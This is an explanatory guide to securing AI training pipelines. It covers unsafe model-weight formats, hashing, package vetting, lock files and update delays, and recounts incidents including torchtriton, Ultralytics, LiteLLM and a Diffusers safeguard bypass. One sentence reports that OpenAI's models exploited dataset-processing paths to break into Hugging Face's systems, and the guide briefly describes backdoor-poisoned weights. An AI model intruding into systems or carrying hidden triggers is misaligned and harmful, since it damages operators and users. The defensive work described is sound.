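# Security controls for AI training pipelines: verified libraries, safe model-weight formats and access logging

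## What a training pipeline takes in and where it can be attacked

A training pipeline is the sequence of machines, programs and files that turns a dataset and a starting model into a trained model. Its output is mostly weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, stored in one or more files. Most organisations don't build the whole sequence themselves. They install software that outsiders maintain, download models that other organisations trained, and rent storage for the results. An attacker can therefore reach an organisation by tampering with a component it chooses to install or load, which security engineers call a supply-chain attack. Security controls for training pipelines limit what other people's code and models can do inside the pipeline, and make it hard for anyone to copy or change the weights that leave it.

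Much of pipeline security depends on how programs save and open files. A running program holds a model in memory as a set of objects. Serialisation turns those objects into bytes in a file, and deserialisation rebuilds them. If the file uses a data-only format, the loader reads numbers and puts them in place. A file in pickle, Python's built-in format, is a list of instructions, some of which can call functions, so opening it can amount to running a program.

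The other basic tool is the hash, a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a common hash function, reduces a file of any size to 64 hexadecimal characters. Changing a single byte of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A team that records a file's hash can later check whether the file has changed, but not whether it was harmless to begin with. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), Australia's cyber security agency, warns that checksums, hashes and signatures verify a file against its source but do not detect changes made before publication.

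### The example team

A hypothetical team of 12 people downloads an open model with 7 billion parameters (learned numbers) and fine-tunes it, which means they continue training it on their own data. The weights take up 14 GB at two bytes per parameter. The team trains the model on one server with eight GPUs, the processors that do the arithmetic, and keeps its checkpoints in a cloud storage bucket.

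A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model during or after training, and it often holds more than the weights. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, keeps two running averages for every parameter. For a model with 7 billion parameters, these averages add 56 GB at four bytes each, so a checkpoint that the team can resume training from is about 70 GB.

### From the developer's laptop to the bucket

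A developer starts by writing the training script on a laptop. The same laptop holds an editor with its extensions, many Python packages, and credentials for the model hub, the storage bucket and the GPU server. Any program that runs under the developer's account can read credentials stored in ordinary files, so in practice the team trusts every program on the laptop, including forgotten ones. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), published by the US standards agency NIST, recommends continuously monitoring every development environment for secrets stored as plain text.

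A Python package is code that runs when a script imports it, and some packages also include a build script that runs during installation. Packages also have dependencies, which are other packages they need to run, so a team that picks ten packages ends up trusting the maintainers of many more. Attackers publish packages under names that differ by a letter from popular ones. They can also publish under the real name if they gain control of a project's releases, as in the compromise of LiteLLM, a library for calling language models. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a 2024 case in which people who installed a compromised release of an AI library also installed cryptocurrency-mining malware.

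The script goes from the laptop to the build system, the automated service that tests, packages and publishes software. The build system executes whatever the project's configuration lists, so anyone who can edit that configuration, or tamper with a tool the system downloads, can run code there. It also holds the credentials for delivering its output to the GPU server, which runs that output as the team's own work.

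The 7-billion-parameter model arrives from a public model hub. Hugging Face, the largest, hosted over 1.8 million models when Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PICKLEBALL*, studied how people share them. Whether code can run at this step depends first on the file format. Pickle, TorchScript and H5 files can carry code that runs on loading. TensorFlow SavedModel and ONNX files permit operations that an attacker could abuse in particular settings, though Kellas and colleagues knew of no real attack that had done so. Safetensors files hold only the weights and a description of them. In March 2025, 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month still contained a pickle model. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) advise developers to treat third-party models and serialised weights as untrusted third-party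 code, and to scan and isolate them on import (joint guidelines, also published by the Australian Signals Directorate, 2023).

A safe weight format does not fully protect users, because a model repository also contains configuration files and sometimes Python scripts. Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models, has a setting called `trust_remote_code` that is meant to stop such scripts from running until the user agrees. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* reported in July 2026 that the security firm Zafran had found several ways around it. In one, the user names no custom pipeline, Python turns the missing value into the word "None", and the loader looks for a file called `None.py`. The safety check followed a different path through the program and ignored that file name, so an attacker who put a `None.py` in a repository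 could run code on the machine of anyone who loaded the model. In another, the library checked the configuration in one request and fetched the model in a second, and an attacker could swap the configuration in the roughly 0.3 seconds between them. Hugging Face fixed these flaws in version 0.38.0 by moving the check to the point where the code loads.

A dataset can carry an attack even when it is only a table of text, because a program has to download, unpack and convert it, and a flaw in that program can let a crafted record run code. OpenAI's models exploited dataset-processing paths when they broke into Hugging Face's production systems in July 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The training team also trusts the examples themselves, which determine what the model learns. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to hold external data on isolated systems and test it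 before moving it to internal ones.

A single process on the GPU server imports the libraries, opens the downloaded weights, reads the data and holds a key to the storage bucket. Code from any of these sources runs with the full privileges of the training job unless the team has isolated it, so a malicious function in a minor logging package can read the same files as the training script.

Every few hours the job writes a checkpoint to the bucket, and after a crash it reads the latest one back. Teams tend to trust their own checkpoints more than files from outside, but resuming from a pickle checkpoint executes the instructions in it, so anyone who can write to the bucket can run code on the GPU server at the next restart. The NCSC and CISA guidelines call for hashes or signatures of model files and checkpoints as soon as training finishes, but a checkpoint reloaded during a run needs its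 hash before then.

Credentials connect all these places. The storage service grants access to anyone who presents a valid key, and it has no independent way to detect that someone outside the team has obtained one. If a team copies a single key with read, write and delete access to 12 laptops and the server, the weights are only as secure as the least secure of those 13 machines.

### Four harms that need different controls

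Malicious code in a package runs when the package is installed or imported, usually before any model is present. Defending against it means choosing packages carefully, pinning their exact versions and limiting what the machine can access. Converting models to safetensors does not protect against this attack.

Malicious code in a model file runs when someone loads the file. A team can refuse formats that allow code to run this way, or open them with a restricted loader, which allows only functions and classes on an approved list. The team can also scan the file before loading it. Package checks don't prevent this attack, because the library that opens the file may be genuine and working as its developers intended.

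A model's weights can also produce harmful behaviour without any malicious code. The Australian Signals Directorate describes backdoor poisoning, in which an attacker trains a model to behave normally until a hidden trigger appears in its input. Such a model loads safely from a data-only file and passes a malware scan because the file contains only numbers, and its hash will match too. The team can test the model's behaviour and investigate its origin, but both methods are much weaker than a rule that bans executable files.

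An employee, or an outsider with a stolen key, can steal or alter the model even if the software and the original files are sound. Copying 14 GB over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about two minutes. Since the base model is public, a thief gains the team's fine-tuning work and perhaps some of its training data, which attackers can sometimes extract from a model. Alteration may be worse, because the team keeps using the altered model.

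One attack can cause several of these harms. Suppose a malicious package on a developer's laptop reads the storage bucket's access key and sends it to an attacker, who overwrites last night's checkpoint with a backdoored one. Stricter package rules could prevent the theft, and a key without write permission would protect the checkpoint. A hash of the original checkpoint would at least expose the swap if it were kept outside the bucket, since the attacker could replace a hash stored beside the checkpoint.

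In the table, "partly" means that a control makes a harm less likely or limits its damage, and "afterwards" means that it helps only once the harm has begun.

| Control | Malicious code in a package | Malicious code in a model file | Harmful learned behaviour | Theft or alteration by someone with access | What it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting and locking library versions | Partly | No | No | No | A release that was already malicious when the team approved it |
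| Scanning model files | No | Partly | No | No | Code that the scanner does not recognise |
| Restricted loader | No | Mostly | No | No | Flaws in the loader, or attacks assembled from permitted functions |
| Data-only weight format | No | Yes, for the weight file | No | No | Scripts that come with the weights; backdoors in the numbers |
| Hashes and signatures | Partly | Partly | No | Partly: exposes alteration | Anything harmful that was there before hashing or signing; copying |
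| Testing the model's behaviour | No | No | Partly | Partly: may expose alteration | A backdoor whose trigger no test includes |
| Limits on access and outgoing traffic | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Misuse by people and jobs that need the access |
| Access logs and their review | Afterwards | Afterwards | No | Afterwards | The act itself; an intruder who can also edit the logs |

### What the official texts ask for

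No law makes the example team adopt the main official texts, although a customer could write any of them into a contract. The NIST profile by Booth and colleagues is voluntary for bodies outside government. It came out of Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, and NIST's catalogue lists the profile as a final publication of July 2024. The profile gives high priority to protecting weights from unauthorised access and to verifying and scanning acquired models, and it suggests that developers consider barring all human access to weights. It also suggests considering secure serialisation, but only under a low-priority task. That ranking looks too low for a team that loads strangers' models. The Australian Signals Directorate takes a firmer position in its 2025 guidance with agencies from seven other countries, which advises organisations to use safe formats where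 possible because they rarely have significant downsides. The NCSC and CISA guidelines of November 2023, which CISA (2023) announced with the backing of 23 organisations, are also recommendations, and they cover access to training pipelines, the protection of logs and the handling of model files.

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards organisation ETSI, was adopted as European Standard EN 304 223 on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw conflicting standards. That duty does not apply to companies, and the Estonian edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no associated directive or regulation. The standard's 13 principles include protecting assets, infrastructure and the supply chain; an operator who picks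 a poorly documented model has to justify the choice and record the risks, as AI News reports. ETSI did not design it for academics whose systems will never leave research. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, has a Safety and Security chapter that covers cyber and physical security and insider risk, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The code is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, whose obligations are binding. The European Commission limits this chapter to the few providers whose models carry systemic risk under Article 55, which excludes a 12-person team fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model.

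## Vetting libraries and development tools before installation

Python developers get most of their packages from PyPI, the Python Package Index, usually with an installer called pip. Anyone with an email address can publish there, and nobody reviews a first upload. About 700 to 800 new projects appear every day, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* on two attacks in 2026. Staff and volunteers remove malware when they learn of it, but users have to decide for themselves which packages to trust.

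The example team asks six questions about a new package: whether the name is right, who publishes it, whether this release was built from the public source code, whether it has known vulnerabilities, what other packages it depends on, and what it can do during installation. The team checks the name first because a malicious package can pass the later checks. For example, an attacker can set up a public repository, build a lookalike package there and sign it correctly.

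### Is it the right name?

Typosquatters register package names a letter or two away from popular ones and rely on typing errors. PyPI has automatically flagged likely cases since 2025. Machine-learning libraries can lead to a different mistake, because the import name often differs from the install name. For example, code imports scikit-image as `skimage` and `faiss-cpu` as `faiss`. *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a study of coding models that run on a developer's own machine, found that both short names existed on PyPI as separate projects. The study's classifier flagged 179 of 823 package recommendations as suspect, and about half of the suspect names were real PyPI entries with odd-looking metadata. These entries aren't necessarily malicious (one belongs to Mozilla), but a developer who installs `skimage` isn't getting the scikit-image maintainers' package.

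Coding assistants also invent package names, and an attacker can register an invented name and wait for an assistant to recommend it, which security researchers call slopsquatting. Churilov (2026) measured how often this could happen in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, giving each of five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek about 40,000 programming questions, half on Python and half on JavaScript. Churilov extracted package names from the install commands and import statements in 199,840 answers, then looked up doubtful names in the live registries by two methods, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart.

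Depending on the model, between 3.63% and 5.02% of the package mentions were invented. The 2024 study that Churilov repeated had found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones, so the open model in the new group now does about as well as the commercial ones, whose rates have barely changed. Python was worse than JavaScript, and 3.9% to 5.9% of the Python answers contained at least one invented package. The five models had 104 invented names in common, and an attacker who registered one of those could reach users of every provider. Coding agents that can look packages up before recommending them may do better, but Churilov's study didn't cover them.

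If the example team's developers get 300 Python answers a week, 12 to 18 of them would include an invented package at those rates. Nearly all of these do no immediate harm, because pip finds nothing to install and stops. Churilov found that people had registered only 25 of 2,282 invented names within about six months, at least one of them with malware. At least 23 other names the models suggested had hosted malware in the past. Developers should not leave a failed name in the project's list of requirements, since a later installation will fetch whatever someone has since registered under it. They should copy the install name from the library's own documentation, and shouldn't take a successful installation as a sign that the name was right.

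Dependency confusion requires no mistake by the developer. It works when an installer searches both a private package index and PyPI, and an attacker publishes a package on PyPI under the private package's name. This happened in December 2022 to PyTorch, the library that most teams use to train models. Its nightly builds, which are daily experimental versions, depended on a package called `torchtriton` from the project's own index. PyTorch explained on 31 December that someone had uploaded another `torchtriton` to PyPI, and pip had installed that copy instead. Anyone who had used pip to install the Linux nightly build since 25 December had the malicious package. The stable version was unaffected.

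The package contained a program that ran when a script imported `triton`. It collected the machine's environment variables, its SSH login keys and the first 1,000 files in the user's home directory, and sent them out disguised as encrypted DNS queries, the lookups that turn domain names into addresses. It skipped files of 99,999 bytes or more, so it would not have taken the example team's 14 GB of weights. But it would have taken a storage key kept in an environment variable, which would have given the attacker access to the weights. The uploader later claimed to have meant no harm and to have deleted the data, but nobody had verified this when Wiz published *Malicious PyTorch dependency 'torchtriton' on PyPI*.

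PyTorch renamed the dependency to `pytorch-triton` and registered a dummy package under that name on PyPI. A team with private packages can reserve their names too. It should also configure its installer to fetch those packages only from the private index, because packages whose names it forgot to reserve would otherwise be unprotected.

### Who published the release, and from what source?

Control of a package can pass to someone else while its name stays the same. In May 2022 an attacker took over `ctx`, which had not been updated since 2014, by registering its maintainer's expired email domain. The new release stole cloud credentials and was downloaded about 2,000 times a day for about ten days, according to bernat.tech's *Defense in Depth*, a guide to Python supply-chain security. PyPI now checks for expired domains, but a new release after years without updates is still a reason to wait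 and ask about the change before installing it.

Maintainers have traditionally published with an upload token, a long-lived secret that works for anyone who steals it. Trusted Publishing replaces it with the identity of the build system. Many projects also publish an attestation, a signed statement of which build system published a file. PyPI's documentation on publishing and PyPI's *Security model and considerations* for attestations describe the steps, which for a project on GitHub run roughly as follows:

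1. A maintainer tells PyPI which repository and which workflow file, for example `release.yml`, may publish the package. A workflow is a list of commands that GitHub runs automatically.
2. When the workflow runs, GitHub issues it an identity token, a short-lived credential that names the repository and the workflow.
3. The workflow sends this token to PyPI, which checks it against the maintainer's settings and returns an upload token that expires after 15 minutes.
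4. To make an attestation, the workflow generates a temporary pair of keys. It sends the public key and an identity token to Fulcio, the certificate authority of a signing service called Sigstore. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that binds the key to the repository and workflow.
5. The workflow uses the private key to sign a statement that contains the package file's name and SHA-256 hash. It can then discard the key. Sigstore's public log, Rekor, records the signing.
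6. The workflow uploads the file and its attestation, and PyPI makes both available to users.

A user can check a downloaded file by giving the `pypi-attestations` tool the file's address and expected repository. PyPI's *Consuming attestations* explains that the tool fetches the attestations, compares the publisher with the expected repository and verifies the signature against the file. A match shows that nobody has altered the file since the workflow signed it. The user still has to learn the right repository from another source, such as the project's documentation. The team can then record the publisher and stop if a later release has a different one, or has no attestation when earlier releases did. Developers can also view attestations on Google's deps.dev and, according to a Help Net Security item listed by Toolradar, on a security tab that PyPI added to its project pages in November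 2026.

PyPI (2025) reported that more than 50,000 projects used Trusted Publishing by the end of 2025. They accounted for over 20% of the files uploaded that year, and their monthly share had passed 25% by October. Only 17% of the year's uploads had an attestation. Churilov counts about 857,000 package names on PyPI, many of them dormant, so rejecting every package without an attestation would exclude most of what a training team needs.

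### What the Ultralytics attestations revealed

In December 2024, attackers compromised Ultralytics, a widely used computer-vision library that had already adopted Trusted Publishing. They planted malicious code in the project's build cache, which stored files that its GitHub workflows reused between runs. The genuine release workflow then built that code into versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42, which it published and signed. Both versions had valid attestations that named the expected repository and workflow.

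The attackers also stole an old upload token that the project had never revoked, and used it to publish 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 directly. These two versions had no attestations and matched no activity in the repository, so a user could have noticed the difference by comparing them with earlier releases. Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024) found in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* that the malicious versions used victims' machines to mine cryptocurrency and were available for more than 12 hours in total.

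The company's chief executive said that the attack appeared to have bypassed PyPI's signing. According to Socket, William Woodruff of Trail of Bits, the security firm that helped build the system, replied that the signatures were valid and that the fault lay in the project's own build system. Woodruff was right, but the valid signatures did not protect anyone who had installed version 8.3.41. According to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), the attestations helped investigators by showing that the first releases had come through the workflow, which narrowed the search to the source code and the build.

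The attackers had tampered with the build but not the repository's code, so comparing the release's Python files with the repository's would have exposed the difference. This comparison is the most direct test of whether a release came from its public source. It works well for packages written entirely in Python but poorly for compiled ones, because they rarely come out identical when someone else builds them.

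Attackers have since obtained valid attestations on a larger scale. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that in May 2026 attackers used the release system of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes. Kurmi (2026) found that the packages had valid attestations at Build Level 3 of SLSA, a framework for grading how well a build process resists tampering.

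Two simpler checks catch some of these attacks. First, a developer can check that the commit used to build a release is on the repository's main branch. Snyk found that in April 2026 an attacker compromised `elementary-data`, a monitoring tool for data and machine-learning systems, by having the genuine pipeline build a commit that belonged to no branch. This check would have shown that something was wrong. Comparing a release's date with the dates of recent commits can also help. In Upwind's timeline for `durabletask`, a Microsoft package, three malicious versions appeared on 19 May 2026, 25 days after the last legitimate commit.

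### Known flaws, dependencies and code that runs by itself

A vulnerability checker such as `pip-audit` compares package names and versions with public databases of reported flaws. It is quick and the team should run it on everything, but a clean result means only that nobody has reported a problem yet. PyPI handled more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025, 66% of them within four hours and 92% within a day. A release can therefore look clean because it is new, which is a reason to delay updates. When the checker finds a flaw, the team either moves to a fixed version or records why its use of the package never reaches the faulty code.

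A developer can run `pip install --dry-run --only-binary :all:` to list everything pip would install for a package, without installing it. Without `--only-binary :all:`, pip may run a package's build script to find out its dependencies. The same six questions apply to each unfamiliar name on the list, since the people who installed `torchtriton` had asked only for PyTorch. Between two libraries that do the same job, the one with fewer dependencies is usually the better choice.

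When pip installs a package from a source archive, it runs a build script, but it only unpacks a wheel, which is a ready-made archive. A team that accepts only wheels therefore avoids build scripts. The code in a wheel still runs when a program imports the package, and sometimes sooner. Each time Python starts, it reads any file ending in `.pth` in its package directory, and such a file can contain a command. The malicious `elementary-data` release used a `.pth` file to steal credentials on every Python start, according to a summary on daily.dev. Two malicious versions of Microsoft's `agent-framework`, published in November 2026, could also run at startup in programs that never imported the package.

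Wheels are zip archives, so a developer can list their contents before installing and look for `.pth` files or compiled programs that the package has no obvious need for. The first installation and import should happen on a machine with no credentials.

### Tools that hold credentials

Developers often make the mistake of vetting development tools less carefully than libraries, even though the tools tend to have wider access. A security scanner reads every file in a project, and the build system often runs it with access to the project's secrets. The LiteLLM compromise began when attackers exploited the vulnerability scanner Trivy and obtained an upload token. A scanner does not need to publish anything, so the team runs it in a separate job without upload tokens or storage keys.

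Editor extensions come from their own marketplaces, where PyPI's checks don't apply. According to an article listed on Security Boulevard's *PyPI security* page, malware called GlassWorm was spreading through one of these marketplaces, Open VSX, in March 2026. It was also targeting MCP servers, which connect coding agents to outside tools and data. The team keeps a short list of approved extensions, recorded by publisher and version, and turns off their automatic updates.

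A notebook server lets people run code on the GPU server from a browser, so anyone who can reach it and log in can do whatever the training job can. Before approving one, the team confirms that it requires a login and accepts connections only from the team's own network, and checks which extensions it loads.

Experiment trackers record the progress of training runs, and many can also upload configuration files, source code and checkpoints to a vendor's server. The team decides which of these the tracker may upload and gives it a key for a single project. That key limits what the vendor's service accepts, but the tracker's library, like every other library in the training process, can still read the storage key. The `elementary-data` case suggests that such tools attract attackers. The package had over a million downloads a month, according to Techzine's *Malicious Python package poses new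 supply chain threat*, and the malicious version collected SSH keys and cloud credentials.

Coding agents need the tightest rules because they may choose, install and run a package before anyone has seen its name. The team lets its agents install only from an internal index of approved packages. If an agent invents a package name, the installation fails even if an attacker has registered that name on PyPI, and a developer can decide whether the agent needed a real package.

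### The approval record

A 12-person team can't read all of PyTorch, let alone everything PyTorch depends on. When the team calls a library verified, it means that a particular file has a known hash, came from the expected publisher and passed a list of checks on a certain date. It doesn't mean that the code is harmless or that the next release will be. The record has to identify the file because one version can include several, and a maintainer can add more after the team has approved that version. PyPI now rejects new files for releases older than 14 days, so maintainers can no longer add files to older versions there.

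The record below is for `pypi-attestations`, the checking tool described above. The file details and publisher come from PyPI, but the team's findings are invented. Because using the tool to check itself wouldn't provide useful evidence, the team looked up its attestation on deps.dev from a second machine.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Package and purpose | `pypi-attestations` 0.0.29, for checking other packages in the build system |
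| File | `pypi_attestations-0.0.29.tar.gz`, 129.0 kB |
| SHA-256 | `2daf3ec46ff4c7123184ec892852b4d4599b78128f01f742a44406a73200c5df` |
| Name | Copied from PyPI's documentation |
| Publisher | `release.yml` in the GitHub repository `pypi/pypi-attestations`, through Trusted Publishing |
| Match with public source | Valid attestation; commit is on the main branch; Python files match the repository |
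| Known vulnerabilities | None on the approval date; the build system checks again every night |
| Dependencies | Full list attached, with a separate record for each |
| Code at installation | Source archive with a build script. The team builds a wheel once, on a machine without credentials, records its hash and installs only that wheel |
| Access | Can download public packages; no storage, model-hub or upload keys |
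| Approval | Two named developers, 1 December 2026 |
| Check again if | The version or publisher changes, an attestation is missing, or someone reports a flaw |

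## Locking library versions and delaying updates

An approval record covers one file, not later releases. If the team's installation command doesn't specify a version of `litellm`, pip fetches the newest release, even if an attacker published it. Most malware on PyPI arrives in new packages, but PyPI's report on two attacks in March 2026 describes another kind, which attackers add to packages already in wide use. They gain access through a project's insecure release process or with tokens stolen from a developer's machine. The malicious release then steals tokens from the people who install it, some of whom maintain packages of their own.

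### From Trivy to LiteLLM and telnyx

The March attacks began with the vulnerability scanner Trivy. Many projects run it through a GitHub Action, a ready-made step that a workflow downloads by name and version tag. Akamai reports that a group called TeamPCP stole an access token from the Trivy project in late February through a badly configured workflow. Aqua Security, the company behind Trivy, replaced its credentials after disclosing a breach on 1 March, but did not revoke all the old ones at once. Aqua explained in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) that the attackers could have used a token that still worked to read the new secrets. On 19 March the attackers pointed 76 of Trivy's 77 version tags at malicious commits. Build systems that used one of those tags then ran the attackers' code, which had access to the build's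 secrets.

LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy, and the attackers obtained the project's PyPI upload token. They published LiteLLM 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and 1.82.8 soon after. Three days later they published versions 4.87.1 and 4.87.2 of telnyx, a telephony library, according to Datadog Security Labs. The malware in both packages collected credentials and files and sent them to a remote server.

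Callum McMahon, a research scientist at FutureSearch, was the first to raise the alarm about LiteLLM, after the malware disrupted his machine. Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys* explains that a bug in the malware made it start new processes endlessly until the computer crashed. PyPI received its first report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload and quarantined the releases about 1 hour 12 minutes later, which stopped further downloads after a total exposure of 2 hours 32 minutes. Telnyx was exposed for longer, 3 hours 42 minutes, although reports from trusted users triggered that quarantine automatically.

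LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* says its packages were live for about 40 minutes. PyPI's longer figure is more reliable because PyPI runs the index and carried out the quarantine, so a team checking its own exposure should use that figure.

People and automated systems downloaded the malicious LiteLLM releases more than 119,000 times in 152 minutes. PyPI concludes that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installs were unpinned, meaning that they accepted the newest version. This roughly fits LiteLLM's average of 15 to 20 million installs a week, which is about 226,000 to 302,000 every 152 minutes. The malicious downloads were 39 to 53% of that. But the weekly average includes quiet nights and weekends, and the attack came on a Tuesday. Trend Micro counted 3,408,615 downloads on a single day around the attack, or about 360,000 every 152 minutes, which would lower the unpinned share to 33%. A third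 to a half is therefore a safer estimate. It is a share of downloads rather than of users, since a build system that reinstalls everything on each run counts many times.

### What a lock file records

A lock file lists the exact version of every package in a project, including the dependencies of dependencies, with a hash for each file that the installer may download. In pip's requirements format, an entry looks like this example from *repeatable-installs.md*, a page of pip's documentation:

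```
FooProject == 1.2 --hash=sha256:2cf24dba5fb0a30e26e83b2ac5b9e29e1b161e5c1fa7425e73043362938b9824
```

The installer downloads the package file, computes its SHA-256 hash and compares it with the hash in the requirements file. If they differ, it stops before installing anything from the download. According to pip's *Secure installs*, a single hash in the requirements file switches on hash checking for every package. The option `--require-hashes` switches it on even if someone has removed all the hashes.

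Each file in a release has its own hash, so a lock file made only for the example team's Linux server may fail on a developer's Mac, which needs a different wheel. The developer should add the missing hash from a trusted record rather than turn off the check or paste in the hash from the error message.

The command `pip freeze` prints the names and versions of installed packages without hashes, and many teams save its output as if it were a lock file. Such a list would have kept a team on LiteLLM 1.82.6 in March, so it is much better than nothing. But the team still relies on the index to supply the right file. PyPI doesn't let anyone replace a published file, but some private indexes do. Checking hashes would detect such a replacement, or a file from the wrong index, as happened with `torchtriton`.

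If a team locks only the packages it chose itself, the packages those depend on can still change. CircleCI's *Reminder*, which advised customers after the attack, warned that a pipeline could have installed the malicious LiteLLM because another package depended on it. Tools such as `uv lock` and `pip-compile --generate-hashes` lock the full set, including these indirect dependencies. The resulting file can be long. Willison (2026) ran pip's newer `pip lock` command on two packages and got a file of 519 lines.

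Python lock files don't cover GitHub Actions. PyPI advises projects to pin actions to a commit hash, because anyone with write access to a repository can move a version tag. A workflow pinned to an earlier Trivy commit would have kept running the old code on 19 March.

A serious weakness of lock files is that they offer no protection when the locked release is itself malicious. If a developer had updated the team's lock file at noon on 24 March, it would have recorded the hash of the malicious release, and every machine using the lock file would then have verified the release against that hash and installed it.

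### Delaying new releases

An update delay, also called a dependency cooldown, makes the installer ignore releases younger than a set age. It protects the moment when a new version enters the lock file. In uv, a fast alternative to pip, the setting goes in the project's `pyproject.toml`:

```
[tool.uv]
exclude-newer = "P3D"
```

`P3D` means three days, and uv also accepts `"3 days"`. For pip, the setting goes in `pip.conf`, where it applies to every project on the machine:

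```
[install]
uploaded-prior-to = P3D
```

Relative delays need uv 0.9.17 or later, or pip 26.1 or later, according to Simon Willison. Pip 26.0 accepts only fixed dates. According to the pip 26.2 release announcement, the delay now also applies when pip installs from `pylock.toml`, the new standard lock file.

A three-day delay would have blocked both March attacks, as would a six-hour delay. With the three-day delay, an installer would have ignored LiteLLM 1.82.7 until 10:39 on 27 March, more than 69 hours after the quarantine. For telnyx, the margin would have been more than 68 hours.

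The setting can cause confusing failures. If uv finds no version old enough, users see an error that no compatible version exists, with no mention of the delay (Python Developer Tooling Handbook, *How to Protect Against Python Supply Chain Attacks with uv*). Apache Airflow, a widely used workflow program, adopted a four-day delay on 27 March. One of its requirements named a release that was too new, so Potiuk (2026) had to lower that requirement to an older version in *Add 4-day cooldown for uv dependency resolution*.

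### LiteLLM again, and other compromises in 2026

Attackers compromised LiteLLM a second time on 21 October 2026. The project had adopted Trusted Publishing after March, but this time the attackers took over the release process. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a master key that someone at LiteLLM had committed to a public repository in May. The team flagged the key, but nobody revoked it. In October the attackers used it to reach an internal system and extract a GitHub token with owner-level access, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM*. They used that token to obtain two engineers' tokens, then started the release with one and approved it with the other. LiteLLM had relaxed its approval rule earlier that week.

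The malicious version, 1.107.0, was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC and received about 49,000 downloads. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) cites 23 million downloads a week, and at that rate one would expect about five times as many in that time. The difference may mean that more users have locked their versions or set a delay since March, although the two download counts may not be fully comparable.

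Either an existing lock file or a three-day delay would have kept a team from installing version 1.107.0. In the table, "partly" means that the malware was still available when the delay ended. The table includes two attacks from 2022, both described earlier, because attacks are not always discovered within hours.

| Malicious release | Time available | Three-day delay | Seven-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
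| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, March 2026 | 2 h 32 min | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| telnyx 4.87.1 and 4.87.2, March 2026 | 3 h 42 min | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0, October 2026 | 1 h 44 min | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| `torchtriton`, December 2022 | Up to 6 days | Partly | Blocks it |
| `ctx`, May 2022 | About 10 days | Partly | Partly |

In May 2026 attackers also published a malicious version of `mistralai`, the Python library for Mistral's models. LiteLLM's *Security Update* says the malware ran when a program imported the library. A lock file made before each attack would have blocked this release and the malicious releases of `elementary-data`, `durabletask` and `agent-framework`. Delaying updates would have blocked any of these releases that PyPI removed before the delay ended.

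### What waiting costs

Delaying updates also delays security fixes. In April 2026, attackers exploited a flaw in LiteLLM's proxy server within 36 hours of its disclosure, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM exploited within 36 hours of disclosure via SQL injection bug*. A user who waited three days from the disclosure to update would still have been running the vulnerable version when the attacks began. The maintainers had released the fix before they published the advisory, so some of the delay may have passed by then, but teams can't rely on that.

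Fixes for known flaws should be exempt from the delay. Dependabot and Renovate, two services that propose updates automatically, skip the delay for security fixes by default. Teams without such a service need a daily vulnerability check and a quick way to lift the delay for one package. How urgent a fix is also depends on who can reach the flaw. A proxy server that accepts requests from the internet needs the fix immediately, while a training job that accepts no connections can often be updated later.

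A second objection is that delaying updates works only because other people don't delay. Trend Micro advises readers to let someone else's infrastructure test new releases first, but if everyone followed that advice, nobody would run a malicious release until the delay ended. This worry is reasonable, since a victim raised the first alarm in the March attack, and did so only because the malware had a bug.

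However, security firms also download and inspect new releases without waiting for anyone to install them. Several spotted the October release within six minutes, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso*. PyPI still took more than an hour and a half to remove it, and a delay protects users during that gap. Scanners would probably miss some well-hidden malware that a real workload would expose, so a universal delay would have a drawback. For now, that drawback looks much smaller than the risk of installing every release in its first hours.

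### Mirrors, fixed images and installs without build scripts

A private mirror is a package index that the organisation runs itself. Some mirrors fetch any package from PyPI on request, so they pass on malicious releases like any other. They may also keep serving a stored copy after PyPI has removed the original. A mirror that holds only approved files gives much better protection, but somebody has to add every file. The example team keeps an internal index of this kind for its coding agents. pip's documentation describes hash checking as a labour-saving alternative, and a lock file is enough for the team's human developers.

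Mirrors can also interfere with delays, because the installer needs each file's upload time to apply them. If the mirror doesn't pass on upload times, uv's delay has no effect on its packages. In a forum post about ProGet, a commercial package server, appplat_4310 reported that ProGet supplied the times in a form that made recent versions of pip fail on Python 3.10. A team should test whether the delay works with its mirror by requesting a package version newer than the delay allows.

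A container image is a packaged copy of a program's whole environment, including Python, the libraries and the system files beneath them. It covers more than a Python lock file and gives every machine the same files. LiteLLM's official image protected its users in March because it used fixed dependency versions. In October the attackers replaced the images too, and the tags `latest` and `main-stable` delivered malware until 14:20 UTC. The team therefore refers to an image by its hash, in the form `image@sha256:...`, which always identifies the same image. Flaws in a fixed image remain until someone builds a new one.

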